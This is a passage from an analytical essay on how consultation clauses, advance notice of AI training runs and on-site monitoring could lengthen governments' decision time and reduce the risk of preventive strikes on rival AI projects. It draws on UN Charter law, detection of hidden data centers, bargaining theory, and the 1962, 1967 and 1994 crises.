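or about 27 minutes. To resume training elsewhere, the developer would also want the training program's working records, which can bring the total to about seven times as much data and the time to about three hours. No consultation period could be short enough to prevent this, and no inspector could prove that it had not happened.

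But the attacker gives up less by allowing time for backups than it seems, because even a surprise attack would probably leave a saved copy elsewhere. An attack after the talks would destroy the same scarce hardware as an attack before them. The attacker would lose more if the training run finished during the talks, since a finished model needs far fewer chips to be useful, and the standstill addresses that risk. Drafters would do better to permit backups openly, because a ban would be unenforceable and an owner that knows its work is safe has less reason to panic.

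The alarmed state would give up surprise, but the training run would be paused and it could inspect the project. The accused state would lose some weeks and reveal a few secrets in return for not being bombed during that time. After what happened to Iran, it would want more than a promise not to attack.

### What the UN Charter already requires

Bryan's treaties and the League Covenant date from an era when states could lawfully go to war. In the Pact of Paris of 1928, reproduced in Sage American History's *Pact of Paris, 1928* (1928), the United States, Germany, Japan and others renounced war as an instrument of national policy. The UN Charter of 1945 went further by forbidding, in Article 2(4), the threat or use of force against another state, whether or not anyone calls it war. Article 33 requires the parties to a dangerous dispute to seek a solution "first of all" by negotiation, inquiry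 or other peaceful means. In a sense, the United States and China therefore already have a duty to consult that does not expire.

The UN Charter has two exceptions to its ban on force. The first is authorization by the Security Council, which is unlikely here because the United States and China can each veto a resolution. The second is self-defense, which Article 51 permits "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers extend this to an attack that is about to happen. The classic test comes from US Secretary of State Daniel Webster, who wrote after a British raid on the steamer *Caroline* that the need for self-defense must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

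A training run falls far short of Webster's test, especially under a consultation clause, because a government that can spend weeks talking has time to deliberate. Some governments read "imminent" more loosely and ask whether the state has reached its last chance to prevent an attack. A government that feared superintelligence could try to use that reading on the last day before a run ends, but it would still have to show that an attack was coming, and its only evidence would be a computation. After Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981, the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the strike as a clear violation of the Charter.

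The old treaties are therefore a dangerous source of wording. Under Bryan's treaties, the parties "reserve the right to act independently" after the report, and Article 12 of the Covenant banned war only for a time. If a clause on AI forbade an attack for 30 days, lawyers and generals would soon ask whether it allowed one on day 31. Article 103 of the Charter settles the legal question, because obligations under the Charter prevail over those in any other treaty. But a leader whose consultation period has run out can still tell the public that every peaceful means has failed, and may feel pressure to act to avoid looking weak. Trump's 60-day deadline worked as a countdown even though it had no legal force.

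The 1973 agreement offers a better model. Its Article VI leaves the Charter unchanged, including the right of self-defense in Article 51 (United Nations Treaty Series, 1974). An AI clause could do the same and add that the end of the period does not authorize anyone to use force. The clause should describe expiry only as ending the pause in the run and the accompanying limits on military preparations.

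A state that is ready to break the Charter might also break a lesser promise to consult first, but under the consultation clause it would get more in return for its restraint. An alarmed government could have the training run stopped within a day and its own engineers inside the building within a week. Under the Charter, it gets only a seat at a Security Council meeting where the accused state has a veto.

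## How much decision time would these arrangements add?

A month of consultation is possible only if the alarmed government still has a month in which a strike would work. The earlier formula for decision time can answer that once its terms are split into intervals that a government could estimate:

decision time = notice period + length of run − days to discover the run − days to assess it − days to prepare a strike.

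The rival's available time starts on the first day of the training run, or when notice arrives if there is any. With notice, the rival doesn't have to discover the run itself. In both cases, the time ends when the run is finished and the owner can copy the weights elsewhere.

### Three illustrative cases

All the numbers in these cases are illustrative. In the first case, nobody gives notice of a 120-day run. A rival's intelligence service discovers it on day 45 and takes 30 days to work out what it is, and the rival's forces need ten days to prepare a strike. That leaves the rival's leaders 35 days to decide whether to strike before the run ends.

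In the second case, the owner announces the same run 60 days before it starts, and monitoring of the declared site cuts the assessment to 15 days, which gives the rival's leaders 155 days to decide. In the third, a state carries out a 20-day run at an undeclared site, and the rival discovers it on day 25, five days too late to stop it.

| Days | No arrangement | Notice and monitoring | Undeclared short run |
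|---|---|---|---|
| Notice period | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Length of run | 120 | 120 | 20 |
| Discovery | −45 | 0 | −25 |
| Assessment | −30 | −15 | −30 |
| Strike preparation | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Decision time | 35 | 155 | None (−45) |

The second case has 120 more days than the first. Of these, 60 come from the early notice, 45 from not having to discover the run and 15 from the faster assessment that monitoring allows. Without monitoring, most of the other 105 days could be useless, because the rival might not believe the notice and its analysts would then investigate the run much as if they had received none.

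The figure of 155 days is also generous, because the assessment ends 45 days before the run begins, when inspectors can count chips and walk around the building but have no computation to check. If the rival had to watch the first 15 days of training to settle its doubts, its leaders would have 95 days to decide, still almost three times as many as in the first case.

### Fitting in the talks

In the first case, the alarmed government understands the run on day 75. A 30-day consultation would end on day 105, five days before the last useful date to order a strike. A 90-day consultation would end on day 165, 45 days after the model was finished. A government bound to talk for 90 days would know that raising the alarm meant giving up the strike, so it might attack without raising the alarm.

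With notice and monitoring, the same 90 days of talks would begin 45 days before the run and end on day 45 of it, leaving 65 days. In the third case, there would be no time for even a short consultation.

Consultation therefore uses time that notice and monitoring must first create. The talks can last no longer than the decision time minus the time leaders want afterward. If leaders want ten days, the limit is 25 days in the first case and 145 in the second. If two governments negotiated only a consultation clause because it looked easier than inspections, they would have to make the consultation period very short.

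A standstill is the exception, because training stops during the talks. If the developer pauses on day 75, 45 days of training remain whenever it resumes. After 90 days of talks, the run would restart on day 165 and end on day 210. Leaders could order a strike as late as day 200, so they would still have the 35 days they had before the pause.

The alarmed government could also begin the talks on day 45, as soon as it discovers the run, and use the owner's answers in place of some of its own analysis. A 30-day consultation would then end on day 75, when the analysts would have finished anyway, and would use up none of the 35 days. But the government would raise alarms about many runs that its analysts would have recognized as harmless. Asking a question over a hotline would be a smaller first step. If a credible answer shortened the assessment by ten days, the hotline would add ten days of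 decision time.

### How long training runs last

A 120-day training run is longer than most large runs with published durations. A table by Epoch AI lists 95 days for GPT-4, 100 for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 89 for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and 90 for xAI's Grok 3. Falcon-180B, from the Technology Innovation Institute, took 180 days but used about a hundredth of Grok 3's compute.

With a 90-day run, the first case leaves only five days, too few for a 30-day consultation. Notice and monitoring would raise that to 125 days. Based on the published record, a government that relied only on its spies would usually not understand a run until it had little time left to act.

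Runs have been getting longer, however. Epoch AI finds that the training time of frontier language models has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020. It expects growth to stop at around nine months, possibly in 2027, because a developer that starts later can use better chips and algorithms. In a simple version of the argument, a developer must finish by a fixed date and chooses how many years earlier, *L*, to start. If a dollar buys more effective computation each year at a continuous growth rate *g*, the result is proportional to

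*L* × e^(−*gL*),

which is greatest when *L* = 1/*g*. Epoch's central estimates are that algorithms improve threefold a year and that chips improve 1.35-fold for the same money. So *g* is the natural logarithm of 3 × 1.35, or about 1.4, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

If a rival discovered a run of that length on day 45, its leaders would have about 175 days to decide even without any arrangement, more than notice and monitoring provide for the 120-day run. But *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”* tests an earlier version of Epoch's model and finds two of its assumptions false. Most of the model's upper limits fit the runs that have been reported, but the data do not support its account of how developers choose a run's length. The latest run in Epoch's table of durations dates from July 2025, so the trend may not describe the largest runs of 2026.

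### Finding the building, then the run

A rival with satellites should know about a large data center long before anyone trains a model there. Construction takes from just over a year to about 3.6 years, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026), and the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Low-resolution satellite images are available about every three days, weather permitting. To date a site's opening, Epoch AI assumes that operation begins 150 days after the roof is finished. On that assumption, an analyst who noticed only the finished roof would still have about five months' warning.

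These times come from American sites, where permits and company announcements help observers interpret the pictures. Observers would have less of this information about a military site in either country. Finding a building is also much easier than detecting a particular run inside it. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch's warning that even a perfect analysis of a data center may not show who uses it or how much. The 45 days in the first case are best understood as the time a spy service needs to learn that a particular run has begun in a building it already knows.

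The evidence on hidden buildings covers how large a site must be to be found, not how soon it would be found. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites can find most sites above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, if nobody is trying to hide them. Such sites can be recognized by their large cooling equipment, which few other buildings of that size need. The paper cites a test in which a program that classified satellite images recognized every data center above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. A facility with 100 H100s fits in a 12-meter container.

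Deliberate concealment makes the problem worse. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think a site at the upper end would be difficult to hide. Their extreme upper limit is the number of chips with no known owner. Public sources link 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that further work could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million untraced.

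The undeclared run in the third case can therefore be fairly large. If the chips achieve 40 percent of their rated speed, as in the earlier example, 20 days of training would give:

| Hidden H100s | Computation in 20 days | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Nearly twice the total for DeepSeek's R1 |
| 100,000 | 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Somewhat more than Gemini 1.0 Ultra |
| 510,000 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | The same as Grok 3 |

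A hidden site of a size that Koopmanschap and Barten consider possible could therefore repeat the largest training runs of 2023 in three weeks. A state would have to put about half of the untraced chips into one hidden project to match Grok 3's training run that quickly.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more pessimistic. According to a passage quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, if China began diverting chips a year before an agreement with the United States, it could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the Americans unambiguous evidence. The median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before any allowance for detection. In 20 days, a cluster of that size could perform about three times the computation used for Grok 3. The group's members disagree about such projects and describe their uncertainty as substantial.

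Covert nuclear work can go undetected for years. Iran's covert sites came to light in 2002, but *Iran May Be on the Verge of a Nuclear Weapon* (2025), an opinion article in The Algemeiner, dates the country's weapons program from the late 1990s. Outsiders still had time to respond because Iran had years of work ahead. For most training runs, a delay of even four months would be too long.

### How long governments take

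The 30 days for assessment are a guess, but a historical case suggests that they are not excessive. On September 3, 1949, an American aircraft collected radioactive dust from the first Soviet atomic test. President Truman announced the test 20 days later, on September 23. A state that reached superintelligence might give no signal as clear as that dust. According to Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, the state's advantage might take the form of a weapon that overrides cyber defenses, faster scientific innovation, or higher industrial productivity. Analysts with only power readings and intercepted messages would find it much harder to agree on what had happened.

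Past deliberations about using force have lasted from days to more than a year. Kennedy learned of the Soviet missiles in Cuba on October 16, 1962, and announced a naval blockade six days later. Israel's cabinet approved an attack on the Osirak reactor in October 1980, but the attack did not take place until June 1981. In 2007, Israel attacked a secret Syrian reactor more than four months after presenting its evidence about the reactor to the White House. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear program from early 1963 and decided against it in September 1964, a month before the first Chinese test.

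Only the Cuban deliberation would have fitted into 35 days. The Syrian one would have fitted into 155 days, but the Israeli decision on Osirak and the American debate about China both took longer than that. But governments tend to take as long as they think they have. Kennedy's advisers believed the missiles would soon be ready to fire, while Israel's leaders thought Osirak was months from operating. The record shows that a government can decide within a week, but it gives no reason to think that such a fast decision would be a good one.

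### When the run is not the deadline

The calculation so far depends on one long run producing the feared model, but AI developers often work differently. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with only about $500 million going to the final runs for models it released. The rest went to experiments, artificial training data and other research, including the trial runs that Epoch AI says developers use to prepare for a final run. If the United States had announced only the final runs, its notices would have covered about a tenth of the $5 billion.

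Suppose a developer replaces the 120-day run with six 20-day runs, each improving on the last. A rival that recognizes on day 45 that the runs are one project has 35 days to decide, as before. If the rival treats each run as a separate event, every run ends before the rival finishes assessing it.

A 60-day notice hardly works for such a series. The fourth run would start on day 60, so its notice would be due on day 0, before the developer had any results to base the plan on. A ten-day notice is more realistic, but with a 15-day assessment and ten days to prepare a strike, it leaves five days of decision time per run. The two governments would do better to announce the whole program once and keep monitors at the site throughout.

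Important abilities may also appear after the main training run. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months all its gains came from later training. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* also describes a shift from ever larger initial runs to reinforcement learning on existing models.

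The effect on decision time depends on where the later work happens. If it needs the same large cluster for another 60 days, a strike stays useful until day 180, and the first case leaves 95 days instead of 35. But the owner could copy the base model on day 120 and continue the work elsewhere. A step like DeepSeek's from V3 to R1 would take 1,000 H100s about a month, in a building that might look like a hospital in satellite images. If the developer discovered the new ability only on day 130, during testing, the rival could not have known about it while a strike would still have worked.

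Faster AI research would shorten almost every interval except those that depend on officials. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that automated AI research could compress a decade of progress into a year. In the simple model of run length, this would multiply the growth rate for algorithms by ten and cut the best length for a run from 8.6 months to about 32 days. A spy service that needed 45 days to discover such a run would find it only after it had ended.

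Notice would also help much less. For a 32-day run, 60 days' notice and a 15-day assessment would nominally leave 67 days for a decision. But at ten times the present pace, a developer would make 20 months' worth of progress between sending the notice and starting the run, and would be unlikely to still want to train the model it had described. The governments would need to shorten the notice period to a few days and have analysts, perhaps using AI systems, ready to assess a notice on the day it arrived.

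### A deadline nobody can see

A project that improves a model continuously has no particular date after which a strike would be too late. This could make a rival's leaders less anxious. If a strike in June would set the project back almost as much as one in May, they lose little by waiting for better evidence.

But continuous progress may also reach a point after which a strike achieves nothing, for example because the model has learned to do useful work on far fewer chips. The developer might not recognize that point, and its rival would be even less likely to. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that MAIM depends on states observing each other's progress, and that doing so reliably is harder than MAIM's proponents acknowledge.

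Leaders can have less time to decide when the deadline is uncertain. Suppose that the rival understands the project on day 75 and needs ten days to prepare a strike. If it knows that a strike will stop being useful on day 150, its leaders have 65 days to decide. Now suppose that the last useful day is equally likely to be any day between 100 and 200, so the average is still 150. Leaders who want a 90 percent chance of acting in time must plan for day 110, which leaves them 25 days. If they want a 99 percent chance, they have 16 days.

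So although the end date in a notice helps an attacker, it also lets a cautious government wait. For a project with no end date, the two sides could agree on a redline, a capability that neither would develop. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a defense of MAIM against its critics, discusses whether redlines can shape how states perceive the risk. With a redline, leaders would know which development to worry about, but they would still need regular test results from the developer to know how close it was.

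## Would more time prevent a strike?

A government with 155 days to decide instead of 35 may still attack. Whether the extra time would prevent a strike depends on why states fight when they could settle.

### Two reasons to fight

Stanford political scientist James Fearon set out the puzzle in his 1995 article "Rationalist Explanations for War". War is costly, so two states that could foresee how a war would end should both prefer to agree on that outcome without fighting. Suppose A and B dispute something worth 100, A has a 60 percent chance of winning it in a war, and fighting would cost each of them 10. War is then worth 50 to A and 30 to B, so any deal that gives A between 50 and 70 leaves both better off than fighting.

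Rational leaders can still miss such a deal through misjudgment. Each side knows more about its own strength and plans than the other does, and has reason to lie about them. An AI developer may exaggerate its progress to investors while its government plays it down to rivals, so a foreign analyst can't rely much on either statement. Better information could prevent a war caused by such misjudgment.

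The commitment problem is harder to solve. Suppose B is building an AI system that would cut A's chance of winning a war next year to 10 percent. Such a war would be worth nothing to A, so B could then refuse to give A anything. B may sincerely promise to keep sharing, but next year it will have good reason to break the promise, and A will be unable to enforce it. A war today is worth 50 to A, so A attacks even if the two governments agree on all of these figures.

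Robert Powell's "War as a Commitment Problem" (2006) generalized the point. A rising state can compensate its rival for a small or gradual loss of power by making concessions now. If the loss is large and sudden, the rising state may have nothing big enough to offer. Advance notice of a training run lets A see the shift coming but does not make it smaller.

### When waiting is worth it

A numerical example brings the two problems together. A state is considering a strike on a rival's AI project. Allowing for the risk of retaliation, it values striking now at 40. If it waits, it expects 50 if the project turns out to be harmless and 5 if the project gives the rival dominance. With *q* as the chance of dominance, waiting is worth

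50 × (1 − *q*) + 5 × *q* = 50 − 45*q*.

Striking looks better once this falls below 40, which happens when *q* is above 10/45, or about 22 percent.

When the government's estimate is 40 percent, waiting is worth only 32, so it plans to strike. Inspectors then visit the site and find that most of its chips are answering customers' questions. The government lowers its estimate to 10 percent, which raises the value of waiting to 45.5, so it calls off the strike.

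But the same visit can instead cause a strike. A government whose estimate is 10 percent has no plans to attack. If its inspectors honestly report a much larger training run than they expected, and the estimate rises to 40 percent, the government will strike.

Which of these is more likely depends on the government's initial estimate. The possible results of an honest inspection must average out to that estimate, because a government that expected a lower one would lower its estimate today. A government at 25 percent might think an inspection equally likely to leave it at 10 or 40. It would certainly strike without the inspection, but has only a 50 percent chance of striking with one. A government at 20 percent that thinks 10 and 30 equally likely would not strike without an inspection, but has a 50 percent chance of striking after one.

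This result is uncomfortable for supporters of monitoring. No state has openly attacked a rival's AI project, so most governments are presumably below their thresholds for striking. For such governments, more information can only add strikes in this simple model. The case for monitoring therefore has to rest on future alarms. A leak or a satellite photograph could raise a government's estimate from 10 percent to 40 percent overnight, and the two sides could hardly negotiate inspections in the week after.

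Extra time matters because it lets a government see the inspectors' report before deciding whether to strike. At 25 percent, striking now is worth 40 and waiting without the report is worth 38.75. Waiting for the report gives an even chance of 45.5 and an even chance of striking anyway, worth 40, for an average of 42.75. The government should therefore wait, as long as the report arrives while a strike would still work.

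The government could wait even if the delay did some damage to its plans. If the target used the time to prepare, and a later strike were worth only 34.5, waiting for the report would still be worth 40. If a later strike were worth less than 34.5, the government would do better to attack at once. A consultation clause can therefore give the target a limited amount of warning without making an immediate strike the better choice.

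If a government starts at 60 percent and cannot imagine a report that would bring it below 22 percent, it gains nothing from waiting for more information and would use the extra days to plan a better attack.

### Would states attack at all?

Real leaders don't write such numbers down, and analysts disagree about what the numbers would be. Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja argue in AI Frontiers that states would act. A state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could develop weapons faster than anyone else and might even undermine nuclear deterrence. Its rivals couldn't rely on a promise to use that power peacefully. They also wouldn't need unusual foresight, since intelligence services and cyber commands already spy on foreign technology and prepare to disrupt it every day. Poor visibility would push states to attack early or on bad information.

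Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that warning could give rivals time to respond, because they expect the most dangerous stage, when AI systems carry out AI research without people, to take months or years to produce superintelligence. However, their proposal keeps the threat of sabotage as a backstop. If a developer hardened its sites and refused to negotiate, they would take that as confirmation of hostile intentions. That gives owners a strong reason to cooperate, but it could also make a company with ordinary trade secrets look hostile.

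*Refining MAIM* (2025) comes from MIRI, the institute behind the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. It agrees that states will act against rivals' AI projects, but doubts that the threat of sabotage would deter a rival. If the line were fully automated AI research, a foreign government would struggle to tell when a developer had crossed it, and sabotage would probably only delay the project. In the tabletop exercises it describes, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects but never stopped AI development.

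The essay also argues that the MAIM proposal is circular, because a state is supposed to use the threat of sabotage to win inspections but needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. An arrangement both sides accept voluntarily avoids this problem. MIRI would also set the threshold earlier, at chip manufacturing or the concentration of compute, where outsiders can see more. On that view, a warning arrangement should put more effort into counting chips than into interpreting test scores.

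Other critics doubt that leaders would recognize the danger in time. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney argue that a government would have to be highly confident that AI was about to bring a rival dominance before it risked a war. For now, most governments regard training a model as normal business and a missile strike on a data center as unacceptable. Chinese leaders would also have to consider that the United States has threatened a possible nuclear response to a severe enough cyberattack. The United States might therefore gain a decisive lead before China understood what was happening.

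If that is right, advance notice could do harm by alerting a government that had not been worried. Jack Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a similar dilemma in domestic policy in *Import AI 430*. He asks whether experts should explain the power of advanced AI to policymakers in depth or mostly keep quiet about it, since leaders who believe in that power may be more willing to attack. Keeping quiet has become less realistic now that the American and Chinese governments have an official dialogue on AI.

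In a later analysis for IAPS, Oscar Delaney gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If so, he thinks it 60 percent likely that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and 60 percent likely that the United States would then back down. The chance of all three is about 25 percent. The attacks he has in mind start with hacking, and he considers missile strikes much less likely, so the 25 percent is not a forecast of bombing.

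*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 working paper by Burdette and Demelash, examines three scenarios and finds that the probability of preventive war is low in absolute terms. A revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion. In the passages Clark quotes from the revised version, the risk depends on the expected shift in power, on how well force would work and what losses it would bring, and on whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The risk is highest when leaders expect explosive growth, decisive military advantages and a lasting reward for being first.

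Practical obstacles also make war less likely. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay on a Substack about the geopolitics of AGI, points out that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. It adds that intelligence on a rival's progress would probably never be reliable enough to justify a war.

Burdette and Demelash think a preventive war to preserve a monopoly on AGI is more likely than one to prevent a monopoly. Most proposals for warning arrangements address the opposite case, in which a lagging state is tempted to attack the leader. If the leader is the more likely attacker, the lagging state risks being attacked whenever its notices show that it is catching up. It would need the leader to accept the same duty to consult.

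Two contributors to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) give further reasons why a state might not strike a rival's AGI project. Karl Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, steal what it can and then put the technology to better use, a plan that an attack would spoil. Fearon argues that AGI won't free any state from the fear of nuclear retaliation. A state that tried to disarm a nuclear rival would have to find every submarine and mobile launcher without a realistic rehearsal, and even a perfect missile defense would leave its cities exposed to smuggled bombs or underwater drones.

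A nuclear state whose leaders accept Fearon's argument would expect to survive a rival's AI lead, so the value of 5 for that outcome is far too low. Raising it to 25 raises the threshold for striking from 22 to 40 percent. Because so much depends on what leaders believe, Mueller advises the leading country not to oversell AGI as a weapon, though he concedes that companies seeking investment have strong reasons to do so.

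Delaney and the RAND authors disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Covert hacking of AI projects seems fairly likely, while open bombing by the United States or China seems unlikely unless leaders become convinced they are about to lose everything. Warning arrangements probably do least to prevent hacking, since a state can begin it on weak evidence.

Another dispute is whether a longer race is safer. Sarah Kreps, in the same collection, thinks the main danger is a long, murky period before AGI, when states are likely to misjudge each other. She suggests that a faster and more transparent race might be more stable. Miles Brundage argues that speed makes companies and countries cut corners on safety. The length of the race doesn't determine how long a government has to consider an alarm, which can be months in a fast race or a slow one. But if Kreps is right, a treaty that slowed AI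 development without making it more transparent would prolong the most dangerous period.

### Could the leader make itself less frightening?

A rival can also lose its motive to attack if it comes to believe the leader would not abuse its power. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study how the United States might persuade rivals of this. They use "restraint" to mean a decision not to threaten the survival of other countries, even if AI made that easy.

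They observe that a rival's fear rests on three beliefs: that AI can bring dominance, that the United States is on track to get it, and that it would use it to crush the rival. Suppose Beijing gives each of these a 50 percent chance, assuming the ones before it are true. The chance of the outcome it fears is then 12.5 percent, below the threshold of 22. Now suppose AI progresses quickly and honest notices report it, so that the first two beliefs rise to 80 percent. The total becomes

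0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 32 percent,

and a strike looks worthwhile. To bring the total back below the threshold, the United States would have to persuade Beijing that the chance of hostile use was under about 35 percent. Inspectors in a data center can't show that, because it depends on what an American government would do later.

The promise has to hold even after the balance of power has changed. A consequence that would restrain the United States today might matter little to it once it was dominant. Its intentions could also change, because governments change and leaders may grow more ambitious once dominance is within reach. Patell and Guest test several kinds of promise against these two problems.

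A government that breaks a public pledge loses some of its reputation, but a dominant state might not mind. Spending money to prove good intentions works no better. An aggressive government has even more to gain than a restrained one from avoiding an attack while it builds its system, so it would pay just as willingly. An escrow is more promising. The United States would hand over assets and get them back only if it kept its word. But the assets would have to be worth more than domination, and hardly any government has experience with such a scheme.

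The strongest guarantee would be AI systems that could not or would not help subdue another country. Developers don't yet know how to make models refuse reliably. Rivals would also have to confirm that no other powerful system existed in secret, which raises the problem of undeclared sites again. And a model that refused to design weapons could still produce scientific discoveries that someone else turned into weapons.

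Patell and Guest concede that these measures would probably not fully reassure a rival that was certain of both American dominance and American hostility. Most rivals are less certain, and some may expect to catch up within a few years, in which case a promise only has to last until then. Delaney is more skeptical and finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could do beforehand that would bind it afterward, though he mentions the idea of instructing its AI models never to help overthrow a foreign government.

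Regular talks can support restraint, though words alone prove little. Patell and Guest point out that each meeting lets a new administration renew a promise of restraint. American officials could also learn whether the other side believes the promise and whether an attack is under discussion.

### What leaders did with the time

When President Kennedy's advisers first met about the Soviet missiles in Cuba in October 1962, most favored an air strike. They kept the discovery secret for six days, and several changed their minds. On October 21 the general in charge of the Air Force's tactical aircraft told Kennedy that he could not promise to destroy all the missiles. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, later wrote that if the group had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would have chosen a much more dangerous course.

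The Americans also used the time to prepare an attack, gathering an invasion force in the southeastern United States and readying air strikes. Even with more time, they never discovered that Soviet troops in Cuba had battlefield nuclear weapons.

The crisis ended when Khrushchev withdrew the missiles in exchange for Kennedy's public promise not to invade Cuba and his private promise to remove American missiles from Turkey. Soviet crews took the covers off the missiles on deck during the voyage home so that American aircraft could count them.

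In 1967 Israel waited about three weeks before going to war. In mid-May Egypt moved troops into the Sinai Peninsula, then closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. Foreign Minister Abba Eban flew to Paris, London and Washington to seek help. President Johnson asked Israel to wait while he tried to assemble an international fleet to reopen the straits. At the end of May the Israeli cabinet split nine to nine over going to war and agreed to wait longer.

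Few governments offered ships. On May 30 Jordan signed a defense pact with Egypt, so Israel faced a larger coalition. Calling up the reserves had hurt Israel's economy, but the army used the delay to train them and improve its plans. On June 5, two days before Egypt's vice president was due in Washington, Israel attacked and destroyed most of the Egyptian air force on the ground. Historians still argue about whether Egypt was about to attack, and therefore about whether the strike was preemptive or preventive.

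In May 1994 North Korea began unloading fuel from its reactor at Yongbyon. The fuel contained enough plutonium for perhaps five or six bombs, but it had to cool before anyone could extract the plutonium. The Pentagon planned a strike on the site and expected it could succeed, but feared a wider war. By one military estimate, the first 90 days of such a war would bring 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties. On June 16 President Clinton was discussing reinforcements with his advisers when former president Jimmy Carter telephoned from Pyongyang to say that Kim Il Sung had agreed to a freeze.

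Under the agreement that followed in October, North Korea shut down the reactor and let inspectors watch the site. The United States promised fuel oil, two power reactors less suited to making bombs, and assurances that it would not attack with nuclear weapons. The freeze lasted eight years. Oil deliveries ran late, nobody finished the new reactors, and in 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

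In all three crises, leaders prepared an attack while looking for an alternative. In 1962 and 1994, the accused state had something specific to give up, and the other side could watch it do so and offered something in return. In 1967, the alternative depended on other countries' ships, which did not come, and the military balance seemed to worsen while Israel waited.

Time may matter less than this comparison suggests. A strike on Cuba or Yongbyon risked starting a terrible war, whereas Israel's generals were confident of winning their war. Kennedy and Clinton might have held back even with less time. But they would also have had less time to find an alternative, and neither had one ready at the start.

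### What has to come with the warning

When the fear is well founded, warning needs to come with something that changes the choice. In the numerical example, the threshold for a strike is the harmless outcome minus the value of striking, divided by the harmless outcome minus the value of living under a dominant rival. Changing one value at a time gives:

| Measure | Change in the example | A strike pays above |
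|---|---|---|
| Warning alone | None | 22% |
| Shared benefits while peace lasts | Harmless outcome worth 60 instead of 50 | 36% |
| Guarantees, or defenses that make a rival's dominance survivable | Dominance worth 25 instead of 5 | 40% |
| A project that is harder to destroy | Strike worth 30 instead of 40 | 44% |
| Limits on the project | The chance of dominance falls | 22%, but the estimate is lower |

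Limits do the most to reduce the commitment problem, because a state that never gains overwhelming power can't break a promise about how to use it. In Delaney's analysis, a wide gap between American and Chinese AI would disempower China, so a rule that kept the two within a few months of each other might be enough, without stopping all progress. Such a rule would have to bind both sides. Delaney expects that the United States would escalate if China attacked American AI projects while racing ahead with its own, but he thinks a China worried enough to attack would probably accept limits too.

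Shared benefits work best when they continue only as long as both sides behave, as Mueller notes about rewards in general. For example, one government might give the other early access to medical discoveries made with its AI. Sharing the AI technology itself is riskier. Mueller warns in Kreps and colleagues that technology sharing and transparency can each calm a rival's suspicions but also make the rival better able to attack.

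Without relying on anyone's promise, the frightened state can make its worst outcome less bad by protecting its nuclear forces and improving its defenses. The "AGI Rideout" that Frelinger and Mueller propose would do something similar for the United States, and China could take the same measures. Hardening an AI project makes a strike less attractive once the hardening is complete, but a rival might attack before then, and Hendrycks and Khoja would have states avoid hardening that a rival could see as a drastic escalation.

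The accused state also needs to know that concessions will protect it. Lonergan (2025) explains in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* that a threat works only if the target believes that compliance will spare it. A developer that paused its training run and admitted inspectors, but was bombed anyway, would have been better off speeding up. After the attacks on Iran during negotiations, neither government is likely to accept a promise of safety on trust.

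An alarming notice should therefore include an offer. If a model has passed an agreed danger level, the notifying government could report that the developer has paused the run, invite the other side's engineers to see the results, and propose the limits under which training would resume. The two governments would have to work out most of those terms in advance, because the six days Kennedy had would be very little time to draft them.
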